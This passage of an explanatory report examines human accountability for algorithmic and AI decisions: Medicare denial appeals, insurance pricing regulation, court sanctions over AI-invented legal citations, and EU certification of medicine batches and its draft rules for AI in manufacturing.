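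In July, CMS ordered Virtix Health, the pilot's contractor in Washington state, to submit a corrective action plan after it missed deadlines for reviewing requests, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for records, which show that in the pilot's first three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans over delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. CMS can identify missed deadlines from timestamps, but it would have to check the decisions themselves to find clinicians who approve denials too readily.

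More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to end the pilot by 31 December 2026.

### What appeals reveal

An appeal gives the patient a second human check, often by someone who does not have to meet the first reviewer's targets. In the process the Minnesota court described, an independent organisation hears the first appeal and may reconsider its own decision. The patient can then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. While they wait, patients have to pay for continued care or leave the facility, so even a successful appeal may come too late. Fu reports in *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who can barely walk 100 yards, could not have a back procedure after WISeR denied one part of it.

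Few patients appeal denials, though the share varies widely. Rogin, reporting for PBS, cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of the more than 49 million denials insurers issued in 2021. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports a share of about 12 per cent for the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2023. Members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation, according to a congressional inquiry reported by ProPublica.

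Those who do appeal usually win, and critics often treat the success rate as the system's error rate. The claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" comes from the lawsuit's figure for successful appeals. But that figure covers only the denials people challenged. If a share *a* of denials goes to appeal, a share *s* of those appeals succeeds, and a share *x* of the unchallenged denials is also wrong, then:

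share of all denials that are wrong = as + (1 − a)x

Appeals data show how many denials are appealed and how many of those appeals succeed, but not how many unappealed denials were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, about 12 per cent of denials are appealed and about 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, so about 10 per cent of all denials are overturned. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98 per cent, if they were all wrong.

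| | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Possible error rate among all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10–98% |
| Cigna Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 20% | 80% | 16–96% |
| nH Predict lawsuit (alleged) | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |

The unchallenged denials could be better or worse than the appealed ones. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make *x* lower than *s*. But some people with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal, don't know they can, or have no relative or doctor to help.

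A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have supplied missing records, or the insurer may have decided the claim was not worth contesting. Still, when patients win 80 or 90 per cent of appeals, the insurer has good reason to investigate, and a manager who ignored such a figure would struggle to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

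An insurer or regulator could estimate *x* by having independent doctors review a random sample of unchallenged denials with the patients' full records. If the doctors judged 120 of 400 to be wrong, *x* would be about 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 26 to 35 per cent. For Medicare Advantage, about 36 per cent of all denials would then be wrong. That is far below the success rate on appeal, but it would still mean more than a million wrong denials a year. The insurer could then reopen the denials the doctors judged wrong without waiting for the patients to complain.

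## AI in insurance pricing and underwriting

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover someone and on what terms, and in pricing it decides what to charge. Insurance is the industry most like banking. Insurers need a licence, supervisors inspect them, and they relied on statistical models long before AI.

Part of the finance approach already applies to insurers. Britain extended the Senior Managers and Certification Regime to them in December 2018, and the posts that need approval include chief actuary. The EU's main insurance law, Solvency II, requires each insurer to have risk management, compliance, internal audit and actuarial functions. The insurer must tell its supervisor who is responsible for each, and that person must be fit and proper. Solvency II leaves penalties for individuals largely to national law, so the threat of a personal fine may be weaker than in Britain.

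The European association of actuaries (AAE, 2025) says that actuaries, who estimate the cost of future claims, must also meet professional standards of education, conduct and practice, and that their professional bodies can discipline them. An actuary who carelessly approves a pricing model may therefore face a disciplinary hearing as well as questions from the regulator.

### What an actuary can do about an opaque model

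Car insurers have traditionally set prices with a generalised linear model (GLM), which multiplies a base price by a factor for each characteristic. If the base price is £400 and the factors are 1.5 for a driver under 25 and 0.9 for a garaged car, a driver with both characteristics pays £540. An actuary can read every factor. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of details about the customer without giving any of them a fixed factor.

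The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, explained how existing law applies to insurers' AI systems in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). The opinion leaves out life and health pricing, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, so it matters most for products such as car and home insurance. It makes board members responsible for the insurer's overall use of AI. The actuarial function must control the systems within its own area, such as those that affect the overall underwriting policy.

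EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain their AI's results meaningfully. An insurer could choose a model that people can understand, or use an opaque one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional model, such as a generalized linear model (GLM). For example, an actuary might notice that the opaque model charges young drivers of old cars much more than the GLM does. If past claims justified the difference, the actuary could add a factor for that combination to the GLM. The GLM, which the actuary can understand, would still set customers' prices, although it might be less accurate than the opaque model.

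EIOPA accepts that increased human oversight may compensate for a lack of explainability where no suitable alternative exists. Its examples are systems that process images, video or text. An insurer would find it harder to argue that it has no alternative for pricing, because GLMs already work for this purpose. If it used an opaque pricing model anyway, the value of the oversight would depend on what the overseer did.

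Actuaries traditionally check whether premiums will cover claims, but this check can miss overcharging within a group of customers. Suppose two equally large groups each cost an insurer £500 per person a year, and the insurer uses a model that sets premiums at £450 for one group and £550 for the other. Total premiums cover total claims, so the pricing passes the check even though half the customers pay too much. The actuary would find this only by breaking the results down by group.

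### Why reading files cannot find an unfair pattern

Suppose an insurer's model wrongly refuses 4 per cent of applicants in one group and 8 per cent in another. A reviewer who reads 50 files from each group would find, on average, two errors in the first and four in the second. Even if both groups had the same error rate of 6 per cent, chance would produce a gap of at least two errors about half the time. With the real rates of 4 and 8 per cent, about one reviewer in four would find no more errors in the second group than in the first.

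With 5,000 files from each group, the expected numbers of errors are 200 and 400. If the error rates were equal, a gap of more than about 47 would occur by chance only one time in 20, so a gap of 200 would be strong evidence of a real difference. But reading 10,000 files at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. The reviewer might also find each refusal defensible, since a single file doesn't show how the insurer treated everyone else.

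A statistical test can cover far more cases because a computer compares the model's results with what happened later. For pricing, the insurer can compare premiums with claims. If two groups each paid £10 million, but the first claimed £7 million and the second £5.5 million, the second group paid more for its level of risk. The actuary would want several years of data, because a few large claims can distort a single year. Refusals are harder to test, as they are for banks, so the insurer would need another standard, such as a second underwriter's decisions on a random sample.

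Insurers also have to know who belongs to which group, but many do not record race. New York's guidance mentions, but does not endorse, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates race from a person's surname and address. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If a neighbourhood is home to one in 1,000 of the state's Black residents and one in 4,000 of its white residents, someone with that surname who lives there is four times as likely to be Black as white, so the probability that they are Black is 80 per cent.

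When this method assigns people to the wrong group, it makes a disparity look smaller. If one in five people in each estimated group really belonged to the other, error rates of 4 and 8 per cent would appear as 4.8 and 7.2 per cent. A test on 5,000 people from each estimated group would still show the gap clearly, with 240 errors in one group and 360 in the other.

An underwriter who suspects such a pattern can correct the individual file but usually can't order the test or change the model. A chief actuary with enough authority can do both. For this kind of error, a named manager with a duty to test is much more useful than a person who reviews each case.

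The manager also has to decide what counts as unfair. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and 100 in the first and 200 in the second are too risky to insure. A perfect model would refuse only those 300 people, but its refusal rates of 10 and 20 per cent would violate demographic parity, which requires equal rates. To refuse 15 per cent of both groups, the insurer would have to turn away 50 good risks in the first and accept 50 bad ones in the second. EIOPA warns that some measures of group fairness can contradict actuarial fairness, which means charging people with the same risk the same price. The perfect model would pass a test that compared the groups' rates of wrongful refusal, because it wouldn't wrongly refuse anyone.

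EIOPA leaves the choice of measure to the insurer. A manager whose bonus depends on the model's profits could choose a measure because the model passes it, so someone who has no sales targets should approve the choice before anyone sees the results.

### What four sets of rules require

In the United States, the states regulate most insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023 for states to issue as their own, and Colorado and New York have gone further.

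| | Named person | Board responsibility | Testing for unfair patterns | Reasons for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin and evaluation tool | No | Senior managers answer to the board | Bulletin encourages it; examiners can ask for evidence | Notice that the insurer uses AI |
| Colorado regulation | Title and qualifications, with the name optional | Yes | Yes, but the regulator has to set the method | Enough information to take meaningful action |
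| New York circular letter | No | Yes | Yes, before use and regularly afterwards | Specific reasons and the source of the information |
| EIOPA opinion | Not in the opinion, but Solvency II identifies the holders of key functions | Yes | Monitoring, with fairness measures where appropriate | On request, a plain account of the AI's influence |

New York has the most developed test for discrimination. *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes its three steps. An insurer that wants to use shopping habits to price car insurance must first check whether customers in a protected group would fare worse than similar customers outside it. If they would, the insurer needs a legitimate and lawful reason to use the data, such as evidence that the habits predict accidents. Even with such a reason, it must look for a less discriminatory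 method that would meet its business needs, and repeat the search at least once a year.

The letter does not specify how large a gap is too large. It does require insurers to explain how a system operates and why its variables are logically connected to a customer's risk. A model that nobody could explain would fail this requirement even if its results showed no disparity.

Colorado comes closest to requiring insurers to name a responsible person. Its rules have covered life insurers since 2023, and the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended them to car and health insurers. Insurers that use outside consumer data, such as credit scores or purchasing habits, must report each year the title and qualifications of everyone responsible for compliance, and which requirement each person handles. An officer must sign a statement that the insurer complies, or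 the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. This resembles the statement of responsibilities in a British bank, but the regulator does not approve these people in advance, and the regulation's sanctions apply mainly to the insurer.

Colorado's scheme has a gap in testing. Under the regulation, the search for racial discrimination depends on quantitative tests that the Division of Insurance must prescribe. The Division proposed such tests for life insurers in September 2023, but two years later Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) still advised insurers to watch for guidance. In October 2026 Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reported that Colorado had yet to adopt implementing rules, which is wrong about the governance regulation but may be right about the tests. Without the tests, an officer could truthfully attest that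 the insurer has a model inventory, a committee and written policies even if nobody has compared its refusals by race.

The NAIC's bulletin relies on a written governance programme and lists documents that regulators may request. About half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq. To help examiners check whether insurers do what they claim, the NAIC developed an evaluation tool, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes a 12-state pilot from March to September 2026 in which regulators used the tool in examinations and general inquiries. The NAIC does not appear to have published figures on what the pilot found at insurers, so the pilot's visible results are the changes to the tool.

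Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports that the draft prepared for adoption in November told examiners to consider whether human reviewers can reverse decisions and sometimes do, whether they are qualified to judge the tool, and whether override and escalation rates show that the process works. Examiners would also request documents to support managers' claims. These are good questions, but override rates alone are a poor measure, so examiners would also need results from tests using planted errors or blind second readings.

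The same draft lets regulators exclude GLMs and other simple models, because insurers already have to justify those models when they file their prices. The exclusion makes sense if opacity is the only concern, but a GLM with a postcode factor can also treat two groups unequally, and reading the factor does not reveal the disparity unless someone calculates it. EIOPA points out that European insurance law requires proportionate controls on mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

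### Models the insurer did not build

European insurers mostly develop their AI in-house, but a high proportion buy ready-made components or work with outside firms, according to EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). An insurer's own model may therefore include a score whose calculation none of its staff can examine.

Regulators in Colorado, New York and the EU hold insurers responsible for the models they get from vendors. EIOPA expects the insurer to obtain information about the system's capabilities, its limits and the data used to train and test it. If the vendor's intellectual property rights restrict that information, the insurer should compensate through contract terms, external audits or its own testing. New York encourages contracts that give the insurer audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where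 appropriate and available", so a dominant vendor can still refuse these terms.

New York also bars insurers from relying solely on a vendor's assurance that its product complies. TSB's chief information officer was fined for the same mistake. Insurers in New York also cannot cite a vendor's trade secrets to justify giving a customer vague reasons. Colorado lets vendors protect their secrets from the insurer by sending documents directly to the regulator, but the officer who signs the attestation may then be vouching for documents they have not seen.

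An insurer can test a vendor's model without inspecting its code, much as banks validate opaque credit models. It could send the vendor 10,000 past applications and compare the scores with later claims to see whether the model overstates the risk of any group. It could also change only the postcode on those applications and see how much the scores change. The insurer needs the vendor's permission to run these tests, and notice of updates so that it can repeat them. At the NAIC's summer meeting, a presentation listed an insurer's ability to test, challenge and override a vendor's system among the factors that determine its risk, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance*.

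Repairing the model is harder because only the vendor can change how the score works. An insurer that finds a disparity can give the score less weight, switch vendors or stop using it. New York's search for a less discriminatory method may then amount to comparing a few competing products. A manager can reasonably take responsibility for a model whose code is secret if the insurer is free to test it and drop it, but has little basis for approving the purchase if the vendor forbids testing.

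### Cost, secrecy and enforcement

Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, objected to the draft opinion in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025). It argued that existing law was sufficient and that meeting the new expectations would take significant cost and effort. Insurers that buy a system often cannot obtain its training data or code, so the federation thought reasonable steps to get information from the vendor should be enough. It also warned that explaining a fraud detector too fully could help people cheat it.

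The federation wanted humans to oversee the system as a whole, without a person in every decision. That is the right level for detecting unfair patterns, provided that the oversight includes testing. It also objected to making the board responsible for AI policy, arguing that board members generally supervise and that executives should set the policy. EIOPA kept the duty with the board, but the objection supports naming an executive too, since executives have more direct control over the model. The federation had also called data "free of bias" unrealistic, and EIOPA's final opinion is softer than the draft on this point, asking for reasonable efforts to remove biases.

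American trade groups heavily criticised the NAIC's tool (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). A life insurers' representative asked whether the pilot would be voluntary and whether its findings could lead to penalties, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). The working group received more than 20 comment letters on version 6.0, and version 7.0 narrowed the inquiry.

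Regulators can usually protect trade secrets by keeping documents confidential. States in the pilot planned to use their examination powers for this, according to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Confidentiality is less certain in New York, where an insurer must request an exemption from the state's freedom of information law when it submits the material. Trade secrecy is a much weaker reason for withholding test results from the regulator, which can judge a disparity without publishing the model.

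BETTER FINANCE, a European federation that represents investors and users of financial services, insists that an insurer must remain liable to customers for harm from AI, even if another company built it. That would help customers who can show that a model harmed them, but a customer who pays £550 instead of £500 has no way of knowing that others in the same group are also paying too much. Under New York's rules, a customer would learn which data led to a high price and could correct any mistakes, but the model may be unfair even if the data are accurate.

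Enforcement therefore depends on regulators looking for patterns themselves or requiring insurers to do so. EIOPA's opinion creates no new requirements, and EIOPA will not review how national supervisors handle AI until two years after publishing it. The NAIC's exhibits are optional for regulators. An insurer that expects no one to ask for its figures has little reason to pay for a test that might force it to lower its prices.

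When a test reveals overcharging, the insurer can identify the affected customers from its records and refund them. Colorado's regulation requires insurers to remedy unfair discrimination but does not specify whether they must refund past overcharges.

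## Personal sign-off by lawyers and drug-batch certifiers

Lawyers sign their court filings personally and can lose their licence over them. The other side in a case has a strong reason to look for mistakes in those filings, whereas an insurer can often skip a test because nobody will ask for the results. In the European Union, a named person must certify each batch of medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. Both professions had this personal responsibility long before generative AI, so they can help test the assumption behind the proposal for finance, that people who fear punishment will check.

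### What a lawyer's signature covers

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the law supports their arguments. The court can punish a lawyer who breaks the rule and will normally hold the law firm responsible too. The rule applies whether a citation came from a library, a trainee or a chatbot.

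Chatbots generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Legal citations follow a regular format, so a chatbot can easily produce one for a case that never existed, an error known as a hallucination. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent even in legal research tools that look up sources before answering.

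A lawyer can catch an invented case without understanding any of these systems, by entering the citation in a free database and seeing whether the decision appears. This takes a minute or two. Checking a quotation takes longer because the lawyer has to find the passage, and checking that the decision supports the argument takes longest because the lawyer has to read the decision.

### From Mata to Ayinde

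Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response, but he was not admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found that LoDuca had reviewed the response for style and grammar but had read none of the cases it cited. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years, and there was no evidence that he had asked him about the research.

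Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find seven of the decisions. When the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies, he submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. Castel described the legal analysis in one of them as "gibberish". Schwartz had looked for the full text of that case without finding it, but he kept silent. He testified that he had not believed ChatGPT could make cases up. Castel nevertheless found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, because they had consciously avoided the truth and made false and misleading statements to the court.

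Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is needed to deter repetition. Castel also wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem early, so the fine punished their deception as well as their failure to check.

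Two years later, the English High Court considered together two cases of suspected AI use. In one, a barrister had written that the Housing Act requires a council to accommodate a homeless person while it reviews a decision against them. The Act says only that the council "may" do so. A checker would have had to read the section to catch this error, because the section does exist.

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) confirmed that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. The court can respond to a breach with anything from public criticism to a police referral, but it held that criticism alone would rarely be enough.

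Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison, but a lawyer is guilty only if they knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. A lawyer who never looked up a case may therefore be safer from a contempt charge than one who looked, found nothing and cited it anyway. Professional regulators can fill this gap because they can also punish incompetence. According to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), the court decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers who had cited the fictitious cases.

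The judges also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical and effective measures to ensure that their lawyers understood these duties, and warned that courts would ask about those measures in future hearings. This resembles named-manager accountability, although courts would ask about the measures only after a false citation had come to light.

### Heavier sanctions for the same mistake

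Some courts have since imposed penalties far above $5,000. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a December 2025 Illinois ruling that cost a firm of about 440 lawyers $50,000 and one of its partners $10,000. The partner had used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She said she knew other partners would review it, and they did, but the lead lawyer did not consider checking the cases part of his final review.

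The firm had earlier required approval from its leadership and IT department to use AI in briefs. By the time of this brief, it only told lawyers to review the output meticulously. Several of its lawyers, including the drafter, knew the risk, since they had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI. But each reviewer could assume that somebody else had looked up the cases, and adding reviewers may have made this easier to assume.

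In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in one brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the judge asked him to explain, his answer contained another false citation. In February 2026 she entered default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client suffered the heavier penalty, although it was much less able to check the filings than its lawyer.

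In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. The court told lawyers that confirming an AI's citations were real and roughly relevant was not enough, and that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason", as Steptoe quotes the order.

Government lawyers have made the same mistake. A US federal prosecutor with 30 years' experience announced his resignation in March 2026 after he filed an AI-drafted brief with invented quotations, according to National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist, and two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian,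 which understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. Lawyers may therefore use AI research without deciding to, so a rule to look up every case is more useful than a firm's policy on approved AI tools.

Most penalties are still small. Vaquill AI counted 587 American cases involving lawyers by 12 October 2026. Courts or regulators had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. The median payment was $3,000 in the 158 cases that recorded one.

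Suppose looking up the cases in a brief takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $300. If one AI-assisted brief in 20 contains an invented case, and opponents or judges catch half of these, a lawyer who skips the check has a 2.5 per cent chance of being caught. The expected cost of a $3,000 fine is then $75, so the fine alone does not justify the hour's work. If being caught also costs the lawyer $50,000 in lost clients, the expected cost rises to $1,325 and checking is clearly worthwhile. A lawyer with a good reputation has much more to lose than one already short of work.

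Judges in several cases have said they would or might have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly. Such leniency encourages early admissions, which help the court and the other side correct the record sooner, but it also makes skipping the check less risky for a lawyer who plans to apologise if caught.

### Why the count is not a rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In April of that year, Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) concluded from the continuing flow of cases that the sanctions did not seem to be much of a deterrent.

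A cumulative list of briefs caught citing invented cases can only grow, even if sanctions work. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 2 per cent contain an invented case, and courts catch a quarter of those. The list grows by 50. A few years later, lawyers file 80,000 such briefs, but fear of sanctions has cut the share with an invented case to 0.5 per cent. Judges are more alert and catch half of those, so the list grows by 200 that year. That is four times as fast, even though each brief is only a quarter as likely to contain an invented case.

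The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth (fewer than eight). He may still find older cases to add. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, which would mean that lawyers are receiving fewer invented citations, whether or not they check more.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* gives a reason for caution about that explanation. In its tests, hallucination rates had not fallen steadily across GPT models, and GPT-5.1, at 6.57 per cent, was significantly worse than earlier versions. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. It also found that newer models cite more cases, and less familiar ones, which take longer to verify.

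Nobody knows how many invented cases escape notice. Clio, which sells software to law firms, calculates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* one documented hallucination for roughly every 41,000 American cases filed since the start of 2023. It acknowledges that this counts only the errors someone caught and that many of the filings involved no AI. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* also states that its list does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

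Many of the people on the list are not lawyers, so they have no licence to lose. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted, 885 involved people representing themselves. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classified 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people representing themselves and only 18 as involving lawyers. A test of professional sanctions should exclude these litigants. American entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026, but the use of AI was also growing.

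Courts could measure the rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. Comparing districts where judges had imposed heavy sanctions with similar districts where they had not would help separate the effect of punishment from that of better software. Until someone does this, the list mainly shows that some lawyers fail to check their citations despite the threat of sanctions. Lawyers who check because of the threat never appear on the list, so it can't be used to count them.

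### The person who certifies each batch

European law has required drug manufacturers to have a Qualified Person since 1975. Under the current directive on human medicines, 2001/83/EC, this person must certify in a register that each batch was made and tested in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The firm may not sell a batch without that certificate, whereas a lawyer's unchecked brief can go to court as soon as someone signs it.

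The directive normally requires a Qualified Person to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject. They also need at least two years' practical experience with a licensed manufacturer, including work on drug analysis and quality testing, although a longer degree can shorten this period. Member states enforce the Qualified Person's duty through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They can suspend a Qualified Person once proceedings begin, and national law may add other penalties.

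A Qualified Person cannot personally inspect every vial. They rely on laboratory results, supplier audits and the batch record, which shows the materials, machine settings and any departures from the normal process. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice allows the Qualified Person to rely on other people's work, but only with continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

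Testing the finished product is a weak safeguard on its own. A laboratory has to open a vial to test it for sterility, so it can test only a sample of each batch. If 1 per cent of the vials are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, it has only an 18 per cent chance of finding a contaminated one. The test also takes about two weeks because microbes need time to grow.

Manufacturers therefore validate the process. They show in repeated trials that their equipment and procedures produce sterile vials, set limits for conditions such as temperature and air quality, and investigate whenever a batch is made outside those limits. The Qualified Person's signature depends on this evidence, much as a bank's approval of an opaque credit model depends on tests of the model's predictions. If the validation is poor, even a conscientious Qualified Person may certify a dangerous batch whose records are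 perfect.

The Qualified Person also has a conflict of interest, because the manufacturer usually employs or pays them and they may have to hold up stock worth millions. The law gives them the power to resist pressure from managers, and personal liability gives them a reason to do so. It is hard to tell how much the liability contributes. In the United States, a firm's quality control unit approves or rejects batches, and there is no equivalent of the EU's Qualified Person. Differences in products, inspections and reporting would make a comparison of US and EU recalls difficult to interpret.

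### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

AI can affect a batch long before the Qualified Person sees its records. A camera system may screen vials for particles, or a model may predict when a tank has finished mixing. Europe's existing guidance on computerised systems, Annex 11, dates from 2011, and European Pharmaceutical Review notes that its drafters did not have machine learning in mind.

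On 7 July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a new Annex 22 to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide, alongside revisions of Annex 11 and the chapter on documentation, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Inspectors working through the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the new annex with an international group of medicines inspectorates. It concerns critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

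For these uses, the draft permits only static, deterministic models. A static model stops learning once the firm puts it into use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* explains that the draft excluded adaptive and probabilistic models, including generative AI and large language models, from critical uses. This avoids one problem with licensing an algorithm in finance, because the model in use months later is still the one the firm tested.

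A firm would have to define exactly what the model is for and what kinds of input it will receive. It would then test the model on data that the developers had not used to build it, and whose correct answers experts or laboratory tests had verified. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the firm first has to know how well that process performs.

Suppose a firm's inspectors find 85 per cent of cracked vials, and the firm wants to replace them with a camera model. If the model finds 190 of 200 cracked vials, its detection rate is 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 91 to 97 per cent. The firm can be fairly sure that the model is better than the inspectors at finding cracks. If the model had instead found 19 of 20, the interval would run from about 76 to 99 per cent, and the model might be worse. The firm would also need to measure false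 alarms and test the model on other defects, since a model that is good at finding cracks may miss particles.

The draft also calls for evidence of which features influenced the model's decisions during testing, such as heat maps over images of vials. A heat map might reveal that the model was reacting to a reflection on the glass. This is the use of heat maps that Ghassemi and her colleagues thought worthwhile in medicine. The firm should also record the model's confidence and consider having it label uncertain cases "undecided" instead of guessing.

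Under the draft, firms may use language models for noncritical tasks if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that the output is suitable. In critical uses, a person may make the final decision with the help of a permitted model. If the firm has tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it must train that person and monitor their performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, staff may have to check every output. The draft therefore treats the reviewer as part of the process that needs testing, which hospital and insurance rules rarely do.

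Companies objected most strongly to the exclusion of whole technologies. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many respondents wanted the rules to depend on how critical a use is, what the model is for and what controls surround it. Their argument about determinism has merit, because a deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a firm can often configure a language model to vary much less. But a language model is harder to validate than a camera that sorts vials into good and bad, because it writes free text. The tester has to decide what counts as an error in that text before measuring the error rate.

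A language model might, for instance, summarise 200 pages of batch records for the Qualified Person. If it left out a temperature above the limit, the Qualified Person could certify the batch without knowing about it. They would be in much the same position as LoDuca, who signed a document he had not checked against its sources. The manufacturer might call the summary an office aid, but it could directly affect product quality, so deciding which uses are critical would be a large part of applying the rules.

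The EMA has agreed to reconsider the exclusion of language models. It planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to ask experts whether safeguards could make generative AI acceptable in critical uses, and expected to publish a report. In October, IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the text as a draft. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, reports that the inspectors aim to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. This target is for submitting the text, not adopting it, and the exclusion may change before then.

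### Two signatures compared

| | Lawyer's filing | Batch of medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Minutes to find a case, longer to read it | High, and testing destroys the sample |
| Supporting evidence | The published decision | Batch records, laboratory results and a validated process |
| Time | Often short, because of court deadlines | Weeks for some tests, while the stock waits |
| Who may detect an error | Opposing lawyers and judges | The firm's own tests, inspectors, doctors and patients |

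Punishment may have improved the behaviour of many lawyers, but it has not made checking reliable enough for a court to take a citation on trust. Some lawyers have filed invented cases after widely reported sanctions, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* did so after a judge had warned him personally. These failures occurred even though lawyers should be the best case for the incentive argument, since checking a citation takes little effort, the correct answer is public, and an opponent may expose the mistake within days.

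The Qualified Person has a much harder task than the lawyer, but the law gives them more help. The manufacturer must produce the evidence before they sign, and the sale cannot go ahead without their signature. Courts could borrow this approach by requiring lawyers to attach or link to every decision they cite. Lawyers who had to find each decision could not overlook a missing one, although they might still not read those they found. Court software could then look up every citation on the day of filing. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of detection from 50% to nearly 100% would deter lawyers about as much as doubling the penalty, without ruining anyone who made an honest mistake.

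A bank manager who approves a credit model is closer to the Qualified Person than to the lawyer. The manager cannot look up the right answer for each applicant, and rejected customers can rarely expose an error the way an opposing lawyer can. Fear of a sanction may persuade the manager to ask for evidence, but a regulator can't assume that the manager will know what to request or that the bank will pay for it. The regulator could instead require specific tests before approval, with results for each group of customers, and forbid the bank to use the model until the manager has certified them.

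## Drivers supervising automated cars

A driver who supervises an automated car has a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake while the car keeps moving, whereas a drug manufacturer can hold back a batch for two weeks while a test runs.

### Who has to watch the road

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) distinguishes driver assistance from automated driving systems, which the public often confuses. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer, keep a set distance from the car ahead and brake in an emergency, but the driver must keep watching the road and respond to hazards. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, though it may do so only in good weather or on roads its maker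 has mapped.

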